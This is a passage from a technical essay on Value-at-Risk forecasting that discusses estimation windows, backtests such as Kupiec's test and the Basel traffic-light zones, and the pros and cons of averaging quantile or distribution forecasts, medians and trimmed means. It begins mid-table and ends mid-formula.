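| RiskMetrics, parameter fixed at 0.94 | Large | 2.74% | 2.74% | 2.74% | 2.74% |

More history helped the GARCH model with an extreme-value tail and hurt historical simulation. This is probably because the GARCH equation tracks current volatility, so the model uses old data mainly to estimate the shape of the tail, for which the crash of October 1987 is informative. Historical simulation has to estimate the current level of risk from the same window, and twenty mostly calm years lower its VaR estimate. Even within one model, there may be no single best window, since volatility can change in weeks while the shape of the tail may stay much the same for years.

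RiskMetrics with a fixed parameter has no parameter instability, yet it had almost three times the expected number of exceedances. Estimating the parameter on data from 2005 more than tripled the exceedance rate, perhaps because the calm years before the crisis favoured a value that makes the forecasts react too slowly.

Chiriac and Pohlmeier also ran a regression across all 120 forecasts and found no significant effect of the starting date on the exceedance rate. This is not strong evidence that the window is unimportant, because the regression fits one slope to all methods, and the benefit to some can cancel the harm to others.

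Gallo and colleagues used rolling windows of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 days. Of their initial 960 US stocks, 406 had long enough records for the forecasting test. Their simplest multiplicative model resembles GARCH, but it measures each day's variance from five-minute returns and is fitted by tick loss. At the 1% level, its median tick loss across stocks, multiplied by 1,000, was 0.940 with 500 days, 0.822 with 1,000 and 0.790 with 2,000. At the 5% level, the loss fell from 2.454 to 2.291 and then rose slightly to 2.308. One would expect this pattern if noise is a bigger problem further out in the tail.

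However, forecasts from the 500-day window begin in January 2000 and those from the 2,000-day window in December 2005, so part of the improvement may come from leaving out the turbulent early 2000s. The test also includes only stocks that traded until February 2017, so it excludes companies that failed in 2008.

Comparing models with the same window avoids the first problem, because the test days are identical. The most complex multiplicative model has seven coefficients instead of three, with terms for skewness, kurtosis and the stronger effect of falls. With a 500-day window, in which only five exceedances are expected, its 1% tick loss was 6.3% higher than the simplest model's. With 1,000 or 2,000 days, it was about 3.6% higher. Yet when Gallo and colleagues fitted models to the full history of each stock, the skewness and kurtosis coefficients were statistically significant for almost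 every stock. The extra terms seem to describe something real, but estimating them reduces accuracy by more than the terms improve it.

A forecaster can also keep an estimate unchanged until the evidence against it is strong. Cipollini and colleagues tried this on 25 US stock portfolios between 2010 and 2020. They divided returns by their estimated volatility and forecast the quantile of the result. One of their rules changed the quantile only when the recent exceedance rate left a tolerance band around the coverage level. Only this rule consistently improved on a constant quantile, which suggests that much of what the rules with daily updates responded to was noise.

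### Disagreement between models in a crisis

Danielsson (2008), in *Blame the models*, showed that common models give very inconsistent VaR forecasts even in what may be the easiest case. *Model Risk of Risk Models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2014) compared six common models, each using a 1,000-day window, and measured the inconsistency as the ratio of the highest to the lowest 1% VaR for the same day. For the S&P 500, the ratio averaged 1.76 between 1974 and 2012. It peaked at 9.52 around the 1987 crash and 6.74 in the 2007–2009 recession, but only at about 2 in the recessions of 1980, 1990 and 2001. Leaving out the Student-t GARCH model lowers the 2007–2009 peak to 4.44, but the 1987 peak stays above 8.8 whichever model is left out.

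The published version, *Model risk of risk models* (Danielsson, James and colleagues, 2016), describes the disagreement in calm periods as typically negligible. That seems to understate it, because crises are short, and an average ratio of 1.76 therefore implies that the most cautious model was often well above the least cautious one on ordinary days too. In Boucher and colleagues' comparison of models for the Dow Jones index since 1900, the highest VaR could be four times the lowest even in the quiet years after the Second World War.

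Models' VaR forecasts can differ widely even when no parameters change. Suppose the variance is 1 and the market falls 20% in a day, about as much as the S&P 500 did on 19 October 1987. Assuming normal shocks, a model that weights the last 1,000 days equally then gives a 1% VaR of −2.75%, while RiskMetrics, with its parameter still at 0.94, gives −11.6%, over four times as much. The ratio therefore mostly measures how differently the models react to a shock, and is weak evidence of whether any one model's parameters are stable.

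Boucher and colleagues tried to correct forecasts for model error by learning from each model's past exceedances. The necessary correction was 0–15% for some methods but more than 100% in some cases, especially around 1929 and 2008. They needed about ten years of data to judge its size, whichever model they used. Correcting for model error is therefore limited by the same shortage of tail observations as estimating the VaR.

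### How well the instability is documented

Bernardi and colleagues call estimated parameters "particularly unstable", which implies that the parameters move more than expected. The natural benchmark is the movement that sampling noise alone would produce. A researcher could simulate returns from a fitted model with constant parameters, re-estimate the model on the same sequence of windows, and check whether the real estimates vary more than the simulated ones.

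Chiriac and Pohlmeier plotted the estimated degrees of freedom of the Student-t distribution through the crisis. Estimates on data starting in 1987 or 1996 stayed around six, while those on only recent data were very volatile. A short window would give volatile estimates even in an unchanging market, and they did not measure how volatile those would be. The steady long-window estimates are not good evidence of a stable market either. By July 2009, the crisis made up only about 9% of the data since 1987, compared with 44% of the data since 2005, so even a real change in the tail would have moved the long-window estimate slowly.

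Cipollini and colleagues provide better evidence of real change, since they model the quantile of standardised returns directly. They found that this quantile varied in some five-year periods and was constant in others, whereas volatility was strongly persistent in all of them. This supports the claim that the tail sometimes changes, which is weaker than the claim in the pooling argument.

The instability of estimates from short windows is well documented, but the studies mostly assume that the changes are more than sampling noise. The results of Gallo and colleagues suggest that noise is a large part of the problem, at least for models fitted by tick loss. If so, using a longer window or fewer parameters would be a more obvious first step than pooling.

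## How few exceedances limit the tests of a forecast

"More robust" could mean that a combined forecast is steadier, better calibrated or more accurate. A steadier forecast changes less when the data behind it change slightly. A better calibrated one has an exceedance rate closer to the stated rate, and its exceedances do not cluster. A more accurate one has a lower average tick loss.

A VaR forecast can stay constant and still be bad. Suppose returns alternate between long calm spells and long turbulent spells, each making up half of all days. Returns are normal within each spell, with a standard deviation of 1% in calm spells and 2% in turbulent ones. The table compares four 1% VaR forecasts.

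| Forecast | VaR, calm days | VaR, turbulent days | Exceedance rate | Average tick loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows volatility exactly | −2.33% | −4.65% | 1.0% | 0.0400 |
| Follows volatility, 5% too mild | −2.21% | −4.42% | 1.4% | 0.0403 |
| Constant, cautious | −4.11% | −4.11% | 1.0% | 0.0484 |
| Constant, mild | −2.33% | −2.33% | 6.6% | 0.0854 |

The cautious constant forecast has the right exceedance rate overall, but nearly all of its exceedances fall on turbulent days, when the rate is 2%. Its tick loss is 21% above the minimum. The forecast that is 5% too mild has the wrong exceedance rate, yet its tick loss is only 0.7% above the minimum.

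The evaluation of a pool therefore depends on the criterion. James and Chan (2011), in *Application of Forecast Combination in Volatility Modelling*, ranked forecasts by the gap between the observed and stated exceedance rates. The cautious constant forecast would tie with the perfect forecast on that ranking.

### Counting exceedances

The standard test of the exceedance rate comes from Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*. With x exceedances in n days, the test statistic is

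LR = 2[(n − x) log((1 − x/n)/(1 − α)) + x log((x/n)/α)]

The likelihood ratio statistic, LR, is zero when the observed exceedance rate equals α and grows as the two move apart. A test at the 5% significance level rejects the forecast if LR is above 3.84. For 250 days and a coverage level of 1%, LR is 3.6 with six exceedances and 5.5 with seven, so the test rejects a forecast with seven or more. It also rejects a forecast with no exceedances in the year, where LR is 5.0 if 0 × log 0 counts as zero. Such years are common enough that the test rejects a correct model 9.5% of the time instead of 5%. It rejects a model with a true exceedance rate of 2% only 24% of the time.

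Banking supervisors use a simpler test, which counts exceedances over 250 days. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* puts a bank with up to four exceedances in a green zone, five to nine in an amber zone and ten or more in a red zone. The multiplier on the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities on which these limits are based, assuming that exceedances are independent.

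| True exceedance rate | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model with twice the stated exceedance rate stays in the green zone 44% of the time. If half of all models were correct and half had a true rate of 2%, a green result would raise the probability that a model is correct only from 50% to 67%. The Committee acknowledges that no single limit keeps the risks of rejecting a correct model and accepting a wrong one both low, and gives this as its reason for having three zones.

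The limits for individual trading desks are much looser. A desk loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 exceedances of the 1% VaR in a year, or more than 30 of the 2.5% VaR. Each limit is almost five times the expected number. A desk with a 5% chance of exceeding its 1% VaR each day would still stay within the limit of 12 about half the time.

*A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) cites Kupiec's estimate that a test of a 1% VaR model has a 65% chance of detecting a true exceedance rate of 3% with one year of data, and roughly a 90% chance with two. Campbell describes the one-year test as rejecting at eight exceedances, but the 65% fits a cut-off of seven, and at eight the chance is below one half. Missing such a model leaves the capital charge about 20% too small for normal returns and 27% too small for Student-t returns with 5 degrees of freedom,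 because the model reports the 3% quantile as the 1% VaR.

Bank Underground's *Testing the test* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, points out that fat tails in the distribution of profits and losses also make a given error in VaR harder for Kupiec's test to detect. A VaR that is 10% too mild has an exceedance rate of 1.8% if returns are normal, but only 1.4% if they follow a Student-t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. The fatter tails raise the chance of a green result from 53% to 73%.

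Academic comparisons usually use more data than supervisors do. Over 1,800 days, or about seven years, a correct forecast at the 2.5% level should produce 45 exceedances on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6, so its observed rate will lie between about 1.8% and 3.2% in 95% of samples. A forecast with a true rate of 3% would also fall in this band about seven times in ten. If a combined forecast has an observed rate of 2.6% and its best component 3.0%, the difference of about seven exceedances is weak evidence that combining improved calibration.

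### Testing when exceedances happen

Kupiec's test ignores timing, so four exceedances in one week count the same as four spread over a year. Christoffersen's 1998 test of independence compares the exceedance rate on days that follow an exceedance with the rate on all other days. Adding the two test statistics gives a joint test of rate and timing, usually called the conditional coverage test.

For 1% Value-at-Risk forecasts, the result of the independence test can depend on a single day. Suppose a year has three exceedances, two of them on consecutive days. The test statistic is 5.4, which rejects independence at the 5% significance level. If a day without an exceedance separates those two, the statistic is 0.07 and the test does not reject. A correct model would have two consecutive exceedances only about once in forty years, so most samples contain almost no information about this kind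 of clustering.

The test is also poor at detecting the slow clustering of exceedances of the cautious constant VaR. After one exceedance, the market is almost certainly turbulent, but the chance of another the next day is still only 2%. Distinguishing 2% from 1% would take hundreds of exceedances.

Engle and Manganelli's dynamic quantile test uses more information. It subtracts α from the exceedance indicator in the tick loss, 1{r ≤ q}, and regresses the result on variables known the day before, such as earlier exceedances and the VaR forecast. If the forecast is correct, these variables have no predictive power, so all the coefficients are zero. Including recent volatility would help the test reject the constant VaR, because its exceedances come when volatility is high.

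Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2009), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, compared tests on simulated profits and losses modelled on four trading desks of a large bank. The dynamic quantile test performed best overall, and tests based on the number of days between exceedances also did well in many cases. The critical values came from simulations instead of large-sample theory because exceedances are rare.

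### Why a few days decide a comparison of losses

Each calibration test evaluates a single forecast. To find out whether a combination is more accurate than its components, researchers compare their average tick losses. Every day contributes to these averages, but in very unequal amounts.

Suppose α is 1% and one forecast is milder than another by 0.1 percentage points on 950 calm days and by 1.5 points on 50 crisis days. Over the calm days, which make up nearly four years of trading, the milder forecast can gain at most 950 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.95 in tick loss. A single crisis return below both forecasts more than cancels that gain, because it adds 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485 to the milder forecast's loss relative to the other's.

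The joint score for VaR and ES removes only part of this imbalance. Doubling the return and all the forecasts doubles the difference in tick loss between two models, but leaves the difference in the joint score unchanged.

The more similar two forecasts are, the longer it takes to tell them apart. In the example with calm and turbulent days, a test of average tick loss at the 5% level needs about 330 days for an 80% chance of showing that the cautious constant is worse than the perfect forecast. For the forecast that is 5% too mild, it needs about 33,000 days, or more than 130 years. Counting exceedances would reveal the same error in about 27 years. The tick loss is flat near its minimum, so halving a small error in VaR cuts the excess loss to a quarter but the noise in the comparison only by half.

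The model confidence set extends such comparisons to a whole pool. The procedure tests whether all the forecasts have the same expected loss, using a statistic based on average loss differences divided by their standard errors. Resampling blocks of days shows how large this statistic would be if the forecasts were equally good. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the worst forecast and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. In large samples, a 90% model confidence set contains the best forecast with at least 90% probability.

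A forecast can therefore remain in the set either because it is as good as the best one or because the data are too noisy to show that it is worse. Bernardi and colleagues treated the large number of surviving models as a reason to combine them. But if those models differ in quality and the sample is too short to show it, averaging them gives weight to inferior forecasts. Reporting confidence intervals for the loss differences would help readers judge which case is more likely, because only a narrow interval around zero is evidence of equal quality.

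Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2023), in *Out-of-sample tests for conditional quantile coverage an application to Growth-at-Risk*, found a possible example of this in forecasts of the lower quantiles of economic growth. They found that no competitor beat the benchmark model for quarterly GDP, but some did for monthly industrial production at a one-quarter horizon. They think the larger sample is the likely reason, although the target variable also changed.

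### When the parameters are estimates

The usual critical values assume that the model's parameters are known. Escanciano and Olmo (2007), in *Backtesting Parametric Value-at-Risk with Estimation Risk*, a working paper that a journal published in 2010, derived how estimation error changes them. Suppose a forecaster estimates a model once on R days and tests it on the next P. For a single parameter, the variance of the observed exceedance rate, multiplied by P, is

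α(1 − α) + (P/R) a²V

where a is the change in the exceedance probability per unit change in the parameter, and V/R is the variance of the parameter estimate. The second term arises because one estimation error shifts every forecast in the test period in the same direction. Adding test days does not average that error out.

For historical simulation with independent returns, a²V equals α(1 − α), because the error in a sample quantile comes from the same randomness in the number of exceedances. Estimating the quantile on 500 days and testing it on the next 500 therefore doubles the variance, and a nominal 5% test rejects a correct model about 17% of the time. With 2,500 test days, the rate rises to about 42%. For a normal model with an estimated standard deviation, the rates are 7% and 16%.

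Re-estimating on a rolling window can reverse the distortion. When a run of exceedances enters the window, it lowers the VaR and makes further exceedances less likely, which keeps the overall rate close to α. Under the general version of the formula, re-estimating historical simulation daily on the last 500 days and testing it over 2,500 days lowers the variance to 13% of its usual value. If returns were independent, Kupiec's test would then almost never reject the forecast.

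Barendse, Kole and van Dijk (2019), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall in the Presence of Estimation Error*, extended the correction to joint tests of VaR and ES. They simulated GARCH returns and estimated the correct model once before testing it. With 500 estimation days, 2,500 test days and a coverage level of 2.5%, the uncorrected test of the exceedance rate, at the 5% significance level, rejected the correct model in 25% of simulations with normal shocks. Their basic joint test rejected it in up to 36% of simulations. Correction reduced these rates to 5% for the exceedance test and at most 15% for the joint test, but also made the tests somewhat less likely to detect a wrong model.

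They also tested forecasts for the FTSE 100 share index from a GARCH model with a rolling 500-day window. During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, 4.7% of returns fell below the 2.5% VaR. The p-value for the exceedance rate was 0.02 without the correction and 0.12 with it. The rate was nearly twice what the model predicted, but with the correction it was no longer significant evidence against the model.

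Whether to apply the correction depends on what the researcher wants to know. The corrected test checks whether the model would be right with the true parameters. But a bank has to use estimated parameters, and if these understate the VaR, its exceedance rate really is too high. Averaging is supposed to reduce estimation error, so a test that allows for this error is a poor way to find out whether it helped.

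The correction does not solve the shortage of exceedances either. Escanciano and Olmo found that the large-sample approximation is poor at the 1% level even when the parameters are known. In one of their simulations with 250 test days, an uncorrected test for consecutive exceedances rejected a wrong model every time at the 5% significance level and never at the 1% significance level. With so few exceedances, the statistic can take only a few values, so a small change in the critical value can reverse the result for nearly every sample.

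### Longer samples and more assets

More data would help, but the tests need years of it. Kupiec's test needs about 1,000 trading days, or four years, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the true exceedance rate is 2% instead of 1%. If the true rate is 1.5%, it needs about 3,500 days, or fourteen years, for the same chance. Few banks keep a model unchanged for that long, and a long test can average a period when the model was too cautious with one when it wasn't cautious enough. Testing several coverage levels together also helps, and Corradi and colleagues found that it made their test more powerful in simulations.

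Researchers can also apply the same method to many assets and combine the results. This would multiply the evidence if exceedances on different assets were independent, but markets tend to fall together. If the exceedance indicators of m assets all have the same pairwise correlation c, the assets provide as much information about the exceedance rate as

m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent ones. Normal returns with a correlation of 0.5 give a c of about 0.12 at the 1% level. Twenty-five such assets are worth 6.4 independent ones, and 400 are worth 8.1. If crashes are more closely linked than normal returns imply, and c is 0.3, even an unlimited number of assets would be worth only 3.3.

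Assets that respond to different shocks are more useful for testing a forecast. Berkowitz and colleagues had 2,930 daily observations in total from four desks, which held largely different assets, and the bursts of volatility did not always coincide. Shares from one country are less varied. Adding more American stocks to a test that runs from 2007 to 2009 gives more exceedances, but they still come from the same financial crisis.

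## What an equal-weight average of quantile forecasts can cancel

The third premise of the pooling argument is that different models err in different ways. An equal-weight average is the simplest test of this premise. It has no estimated weights, so any benefit has to come from errors that cancel.

### The guarantee from convexity

On any day, the tick loss of the average forecast is at most the average tick loss of its members. This follows from writing the loss as the larger of two linear functions of the forecast q:

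L(q) = max{α(r − q), (1 − α)(q − r)}

The maximum of two linear functions is convex. Let q̄ be the average of M forecasts, and suppose the return r is above it. The loss of q̄ is then α(r − q̄), which is the average of the M values α(r − qᵢ). Each member's own loss is at least α(r − qᵢ), because it is the larger of the two functions, so the members' average loss can't be lower than the loss of q̄. If the return is below q̄, the same argument works with the second function. Therefore

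L(q̄) ≤ (1/M) Σ L(qᵢ)

for every return, and so also for the average over any sample.

The average forecast's loss differs from the mean of its members' losses only when the return falls between the members' forecasts. Suppose α is 1%, the forecasts are −2.0% and −2.5%, and the return is −2.1%. The members' losses are 0.099 and 0.004, which average 0.0515, while the average forecast of −2.25% has a loss of 0.0015. With two forecasts, this gain is always half the distance from the return to the nearer one. If returns are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, they fall between −2.5% and −2.0% on about four days a year. *Quantile Evaluation, Sensitivity to Bracketing, and Sharing Business Payoffs* (2017) proposes that under any score, a combined quantile should beat a randomly chosen member only when the members' forecasts lie on both sides of the outcome.

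It is much easier for an equal-weight average to beat a randomly chosen member than to beat the best one. Suppose forecast A is exactly right at −2.33% and forecast B is too mild at −1.83%. With normal returns, their expected tick losses are 0.0267 and 0.0315. The average forecast of −2.08% has an expected loss of 0.0276, below the members' mean of 0.0291 but above A's loss, so a risk manager who knew that A was better should have used A alone. If the forecasts had been −2.03% and −2.63%, the average would have been right and both members wrong. Convexity holds in both cases, so risk managers cannot use it to tell which one they face.

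The inequality can also fail for the joint score of VaR and ES. Suppose one model forecasts a VaR of −2% and an ES of −2.5%, and another forecasts −4% and −5%. On a day without an exceedance, they score 0.72 and 1.41, which average 1.06, but the averaged forecasts of −3% and −3.75% score 1.12.

### How much noise an average removes

For small errors, the expected tick loss exceeds its minimum by about ½ f(q) times the squared error in the VaR, where f(q) is the density of returns at the true quantile. The benefit of averaging therefore depends on how much it reduces the mean squared error.

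Suppose each of M forecasts has an error with mean zero and variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

The second term shrinks as M grows, but the first does not depend on M. The table shows how much averaging lowers the standard deviation of the error.

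| Correlation between errors | 2 models | 10 models | 90 models | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29% | 68% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 26% | 29% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 5% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Averaging also reduces the extra exceedances that noise causes. With 250 normal returns, noise in the sample quantile raised the exceedance rate from 1% to about 1.17%. Averaging ten equally noisy forecasts would lower it to 1.09% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, but only to 1.16% if the correlation were 0.95.

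These figures assume equally good forecasts. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng write that the gain from combining also depends on the relative size of the error variances. For two unbiased forecasts whose errors have correlation ρ, an equal-weight average beats the better forecast only if the worse one's error standard deviation is less than √(ρ² + 3) − ρ times the better one's. With a correlation of 0.5, it can be up to 30% larger. At 0.95, the limit is 2.5%, so adding even a slightly worse model can increase the error.

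### Why models fitted to the same data share errors

Suppose crises arrive at random, once in six years on average. A four-year estimation window then contains no crisis about half the time. In such a window, the worst returns are mild, so historical simulation gives a low VaR. A Student-t model fitted to the same returns tends to have too many degrees of freedom, and extreme value theory tends to give too thin a tail. These three methods have little in common mathematically, but their errors have the same sign because they all use data that contain no crisis.

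Even without crises, two very different methods can have correlated errors. Suppose returns are independent and normal, and 1% VaR is estimated from the same 250 days by historical simulation and by a normal model. The standard error is 10.1% of VaR for historical simulation and 5.2% for the normal model, and the correlation between their errors is about 0.52, the ratio of the smaller standard error to the larger. The correlation equals this ratio because the normal model is the most precise method here in large samples, and with any other correlation some weighted average of the two would be more precise. The equal-weight average has a standard error of 6.8%, so it is less precise than the normal model alone. With fat-tailed returns, the normal model would be biased, and the average could be better than either method.

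GARCH models that differ only in their shock distribution share more of their error. Suppose their common volatility forecast has an error of 8%, and each model's quantile multiplier adds an independent error of 4%. Each model's total error is then 8.9%, and the correlation between the models' errors is 0.8. Averaging ten of these models lowers the error to 8.1%, and adding more models cannot lower it below 8%.

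The formula also assumes that the errors average zero. If every model is too mild by 0.3 percentage points on average, so is the combined forecast. Taylor and Wang's pool of 90 methods seems to have had such a bias. Dropping the mildest forecasts before averaging improved the results, so they concluded that the pool tended to be "insufficiently extreme".

### Correlated forecasts and correlated errors

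The correlation between the forecasts themselves can be a very misleading estimate of ρ, because all reasonable VaR forecasts fall when volatility rises and recover when it subsides. Suppose the true VaR varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and two forecasts add errors of 0.3 points that are independent of each other and of the true VaR. The correlation between the forecasts is 0.96, even though their errors are uncorrelated. If the errors had a correlation of 0.95, the correlation between the forecasts would be 0.998. Averaging ten such forecasts would remove 68% of the error in the first case and 2% in the second, although the forecasts are almost perfectly correlated in both.

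Forecasters of a mean can subtract each forecast from the outcome and correlate the differences. This doesn't work for VaR, because the return is usually far from both forecasts and dominates both differences.

Subtracting one VaR forecast from another removes the true quantile and leaves the difference between their errors, which has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). A risk manager can so use the differences between forecasts to estimate σ²(1 − ρ), the part of the variance that averaging reduces. The shared part, σ²ρ, has no effect on the differences. In the GARCH example, they would reflect the models' 4% errors but not the 8% error. Close agreement within a pool is therefore weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate.

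### Averaging quantiles or averaging distributions

So far, "average" has meant the average of the VaR forecasts themselves. A forecaster can instead average the probability distributions behind them and take the quantile of the result. For M models with distribution functions Fᵢ, this mixture, also called the linear pool, is

F(x) = (1/M) Σ Fᵢ(x)

and its VaR is the value of x at which F(x) = α.

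Suppose two models forecast normally distributed returns with mean zero, one with a standard deviation of 1% and the other with 2%. Their 1% quantiles are −2.33% and −4.65%, which average −3.49%. The 1% quantile of an equal-weight mixture of the two distributions is −4.11%. Nearly all of the mixture's far tail comes from the wider distribution, which has half the weight, so about 2% of that distribution must lie below the mixture's 1% quantile. On a $10 million portfolio, averaging the quantiles gives a VaR of $349,000, while mixing the distributions gives $411,000.

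Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the two rules give distributions with the same mean, but that averaging quantiles gives the lower variance. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.50% for the quantile average and 1.58% for the mixture. The VaRs differ by 18%, much more than the 5% difference in standard deviation, because the mixture also has fatter tails than a normal distribution. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (Fakoor, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that averaging quantiles preserves the shape when all members belong to the same location-scale family, meaning that they differ only in centre and spread. The quantile average of several normal distributions is therefore normal. If a bank's models all assume normal shocks and the real tails are fatter, averaging their quantiles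 does not correct that error.

Taylor and Wang infer from the 2013 result that the mixture gives a more extreme VaR. This is usually true at the 1% level when models disagree about volatility, but a higher variance does not make every tail quantile more extreme. For a normal forecast and a Student-t forecast with 4 degrees of freedom, both with a standard deviation of 1%, the average of the two 1% quantiles is −2.49%, while the 1% quantile of the mixture is −2.45%.

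The choice between the rules depends on why the models disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, recommend averaging quantiles if the differences resemble sampling error around one true distribution, and using a mixture if they reflect real uncertainty that the forecast should keep. The example with the two normal forecasts shows the harm from choosing the wrong rule.

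| Rule | 1% VaR | Exceedance rate if the true standard deviation is 1.5% | Exceedance rate if it is 1% or 2% with equal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the quantiles | −3.49% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Average the distributions | −4.11% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

An equal-weight average is more likely to cancel errors between two GARCH models fitted to different windows than between two models that disagree about whether a crisis has begun. In the second case, the truth is probably not halfway between the two forecasts.

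Results from other fields conflict. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles worked better than an equal-weight mixture for professional forecasts of American growth and inflation. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, tested both rules on 49 studies in which experts gave ranges for quantities that the researchers could check. At the 5% significance level, the quantile average failed the calibration test in 28 studies and the mixture in only 2. However, only 26% of the individual experts passed the same test. According to Yu and colleagues, mixtures do better when the members' distributions are too narrow, and quantile averages do better when they are too wide. The two results may therefore differ because the members had different faults.

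Cooke does consider averaging quantiles appropriate for interpolation, such as when experts have judged how widely a pollutant spreads at 10 and 20 kilometres and the user needs the spread at 15. Pooling a model that reacts too quickly to volatility with one that reacts too slowly is a similar case.

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, average along sloping lines between the two extremes and choose the slope from past data. But Yu and colleagues found, using forecasts of Covid deaths, that the better rule can differ between the tail and the centre of the distribution, so the slope for a 1% VaR would have to come mainly from tail data, which are scarce.

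Averaging quantiles also has a practical advantage because it needs only the VaR forecasts. Of the 90 methods that Taylor and Wang combined, only 23 came with a full distribution. For the other 67, Taylor and Wang had to find a skewed Student-t distribution that approximately matched the VaR and ES, so their mixture depends partly on a shape that those methods didn't assume.

### Calibrated members and a miscalibrated average

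An average of calibrated forecasts can be miscalibrated. In the earlier example, returns have a standard deviation of 1% on the half of days that are calm and 2% on the half that are turbulent. One forecast follows volatility exactly, and the other is constant at −4.11%. Both have an overall exceedance rate of 1.0%. Their average is −3.22% on calm days and −4.38% on turbulent days. Returns fall below it on 0.06% of calm days and 1.43% of turbulent days, or 0.75% of all days. Averaging the two forecast distributions instead would lower the overall rate further, to 0.68%.

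The average of the two VaR forecasts has a tick loss of 0.0431. Because tick loss is convex, this cannot exceed the mean of the two forecasts' individual losses, which is 0.0442. It is still higher than the 0.0400 loss of the forecast that follows volatility.

For whole distributions, Howerton and colleagues cite the more general result that a mixture of calibrated forecasts is calibrated only if the forecasts are identical. Otherwise the mixture tends to be too wide. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* gives this as a reason for averaging quantiles instead, because its individual forecasts were already well calibrated.

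A correction for estimation error can also miscalibrate an average of forecasts. Pitera and Schmidt's correction sets the VaR below the best estimate of the quantile to offset the extra exceedances caused by noise. If a forecaster averaged many corrected 5% forecasts from independent samples of 50 normal returns, the noise would disappear but the correction would remain, and the exceedance rate would fall to about 4.6%. It would be better to average uncorrected forecasts and then correct for the remaining noise.

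The VaR of a mixture, like an average of VaR forecasts, always lies within the range of the individual forecasts. Opschoor, van Dijk and van der Wel (2017), in *Combining density forecasts using focused scoring rules*, give an example with two forecasts that are again normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The true distribution is skewed, with its left side shaped like the wider normal and its right side like the narrower one. Two thirds of its probability lies on the left, so its 1% quantile is −4.86. The forecasts' quantiles are −2.33 and −4.65, so every weighted average of them understates the VaR. Adding an intercept would allow the combination to leave this range, but the forecaster would have to estimate that intercept.

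### The median and trimmed means

An average is sensitive to a single extreme forecast. Suppose six models forecast tomorrow's VaR as −2.1%, −2.2%, −2.3%, −2.4%, −2.5% and −2.6%, and a seventh gives −9.0% because its parameter search stopped at the wrong values. The average is −3.30%, a larger loss than any of the other six forecasts. The median is −2.40%. A symmetric trimmed mean drops the same number of forecasts from each end before averaging. Dropping one from each end also gives −2.40%.

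Both rules protect against a faulty minority, but they can also discard a minority that is right. After the 20% fall in the earlier example, RiskMetrics gave a VaR of −11.6%, while a model that weighted the last 1,000 days equally gave −2.75%. If most models in a pool are slow, the median stays near −2.75% just when the fast models are most useful. The convexity guarantee also doesn't cover the median. With two forecasts of −2%, one of −6% and a return of −6%, the median's tick loss is 3.96, while the three members' average loss is 2.64. Neither the median nor a symmetric trimmed mean helps when most models share an error.

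The median is only slightly noisier than the mean when forecast errors are highly correlated. For ten independent normal errors, the variance of the median is about 38% higher than that of the mean. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is only about 1% higher, because most of the variance comes from shared error, which neither the median nor the mean removes.

With an odd number of models, the median also avoids the choice between combining quantiles and combining distributions, because both give the same VaR. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora and colleagues, 2013) proves this. It also shows that if the experts are independent and well calibrated, the median is better calibrated than the average of their probabilities. With two models, the median is the mean, so the two methods again differ.

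Trimming from only one end can counter a shared bias. Taylor and Wang's "higher trimmed mean" drops the mildest VaR and ES forecasts and averages the rest. In the example with seven models, dropping the two mildest forecasts would move the average from −3.30% to −3.76%, which would be a mistake because the extreme forecast is the faulty one. The rule helps only if the forecaster knows that the pool is too mild and roughly by how much. Taylor and Wang chose the number of forecasts to drop by minimising the joint score over the previous 1,800 days, a period with about 45 expected exceedances.

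## Why estimated combination weights are unstable

Equal weights treat a good forecast and a poor one alike. A forecaster who suspects that one model is better can estimate the weights from past returns instead, usually with a quantile regression of returns on the individual forecasts. The combined VaR is

v = w₀ + w₁q₁ + … + w_M q_M

where q₁ to q_M are the M forecasts for the day. The regression chooses the intercept w₀ and the weights to minimise the total tick loss over past days.

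The intercept corrects a bias that all the forecasts share. If every forecast is too mild by 0.3 percentage points, an intercept of −0.3 removes the error, which no average can do. Correcting a proportional bias requires weights that do not sum to one. If every forecast is 90% of the true VaR, it is 0.2 points too mild when the true VaR is −2% and 0.6 points too mild when it is −6%, so the weights have to sum to 1.11.

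The total tick loss is piecewise linear in the coefficients, with a kink wherever the combined VaR equals the return on some past day. Its minimum lies at a corner where several kinks meet, so a quantile regression with p coefficients passes exactly through p past returns. With only an intercept, it passes through one return, the sample quantile.

### Testing whether one forecast makes another redundant

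As in the dynamic quantile test, no variable z known the day before should help to predict exceedances if the combined VaR is correct. The average of

(α − 1{r ≤ v}) z

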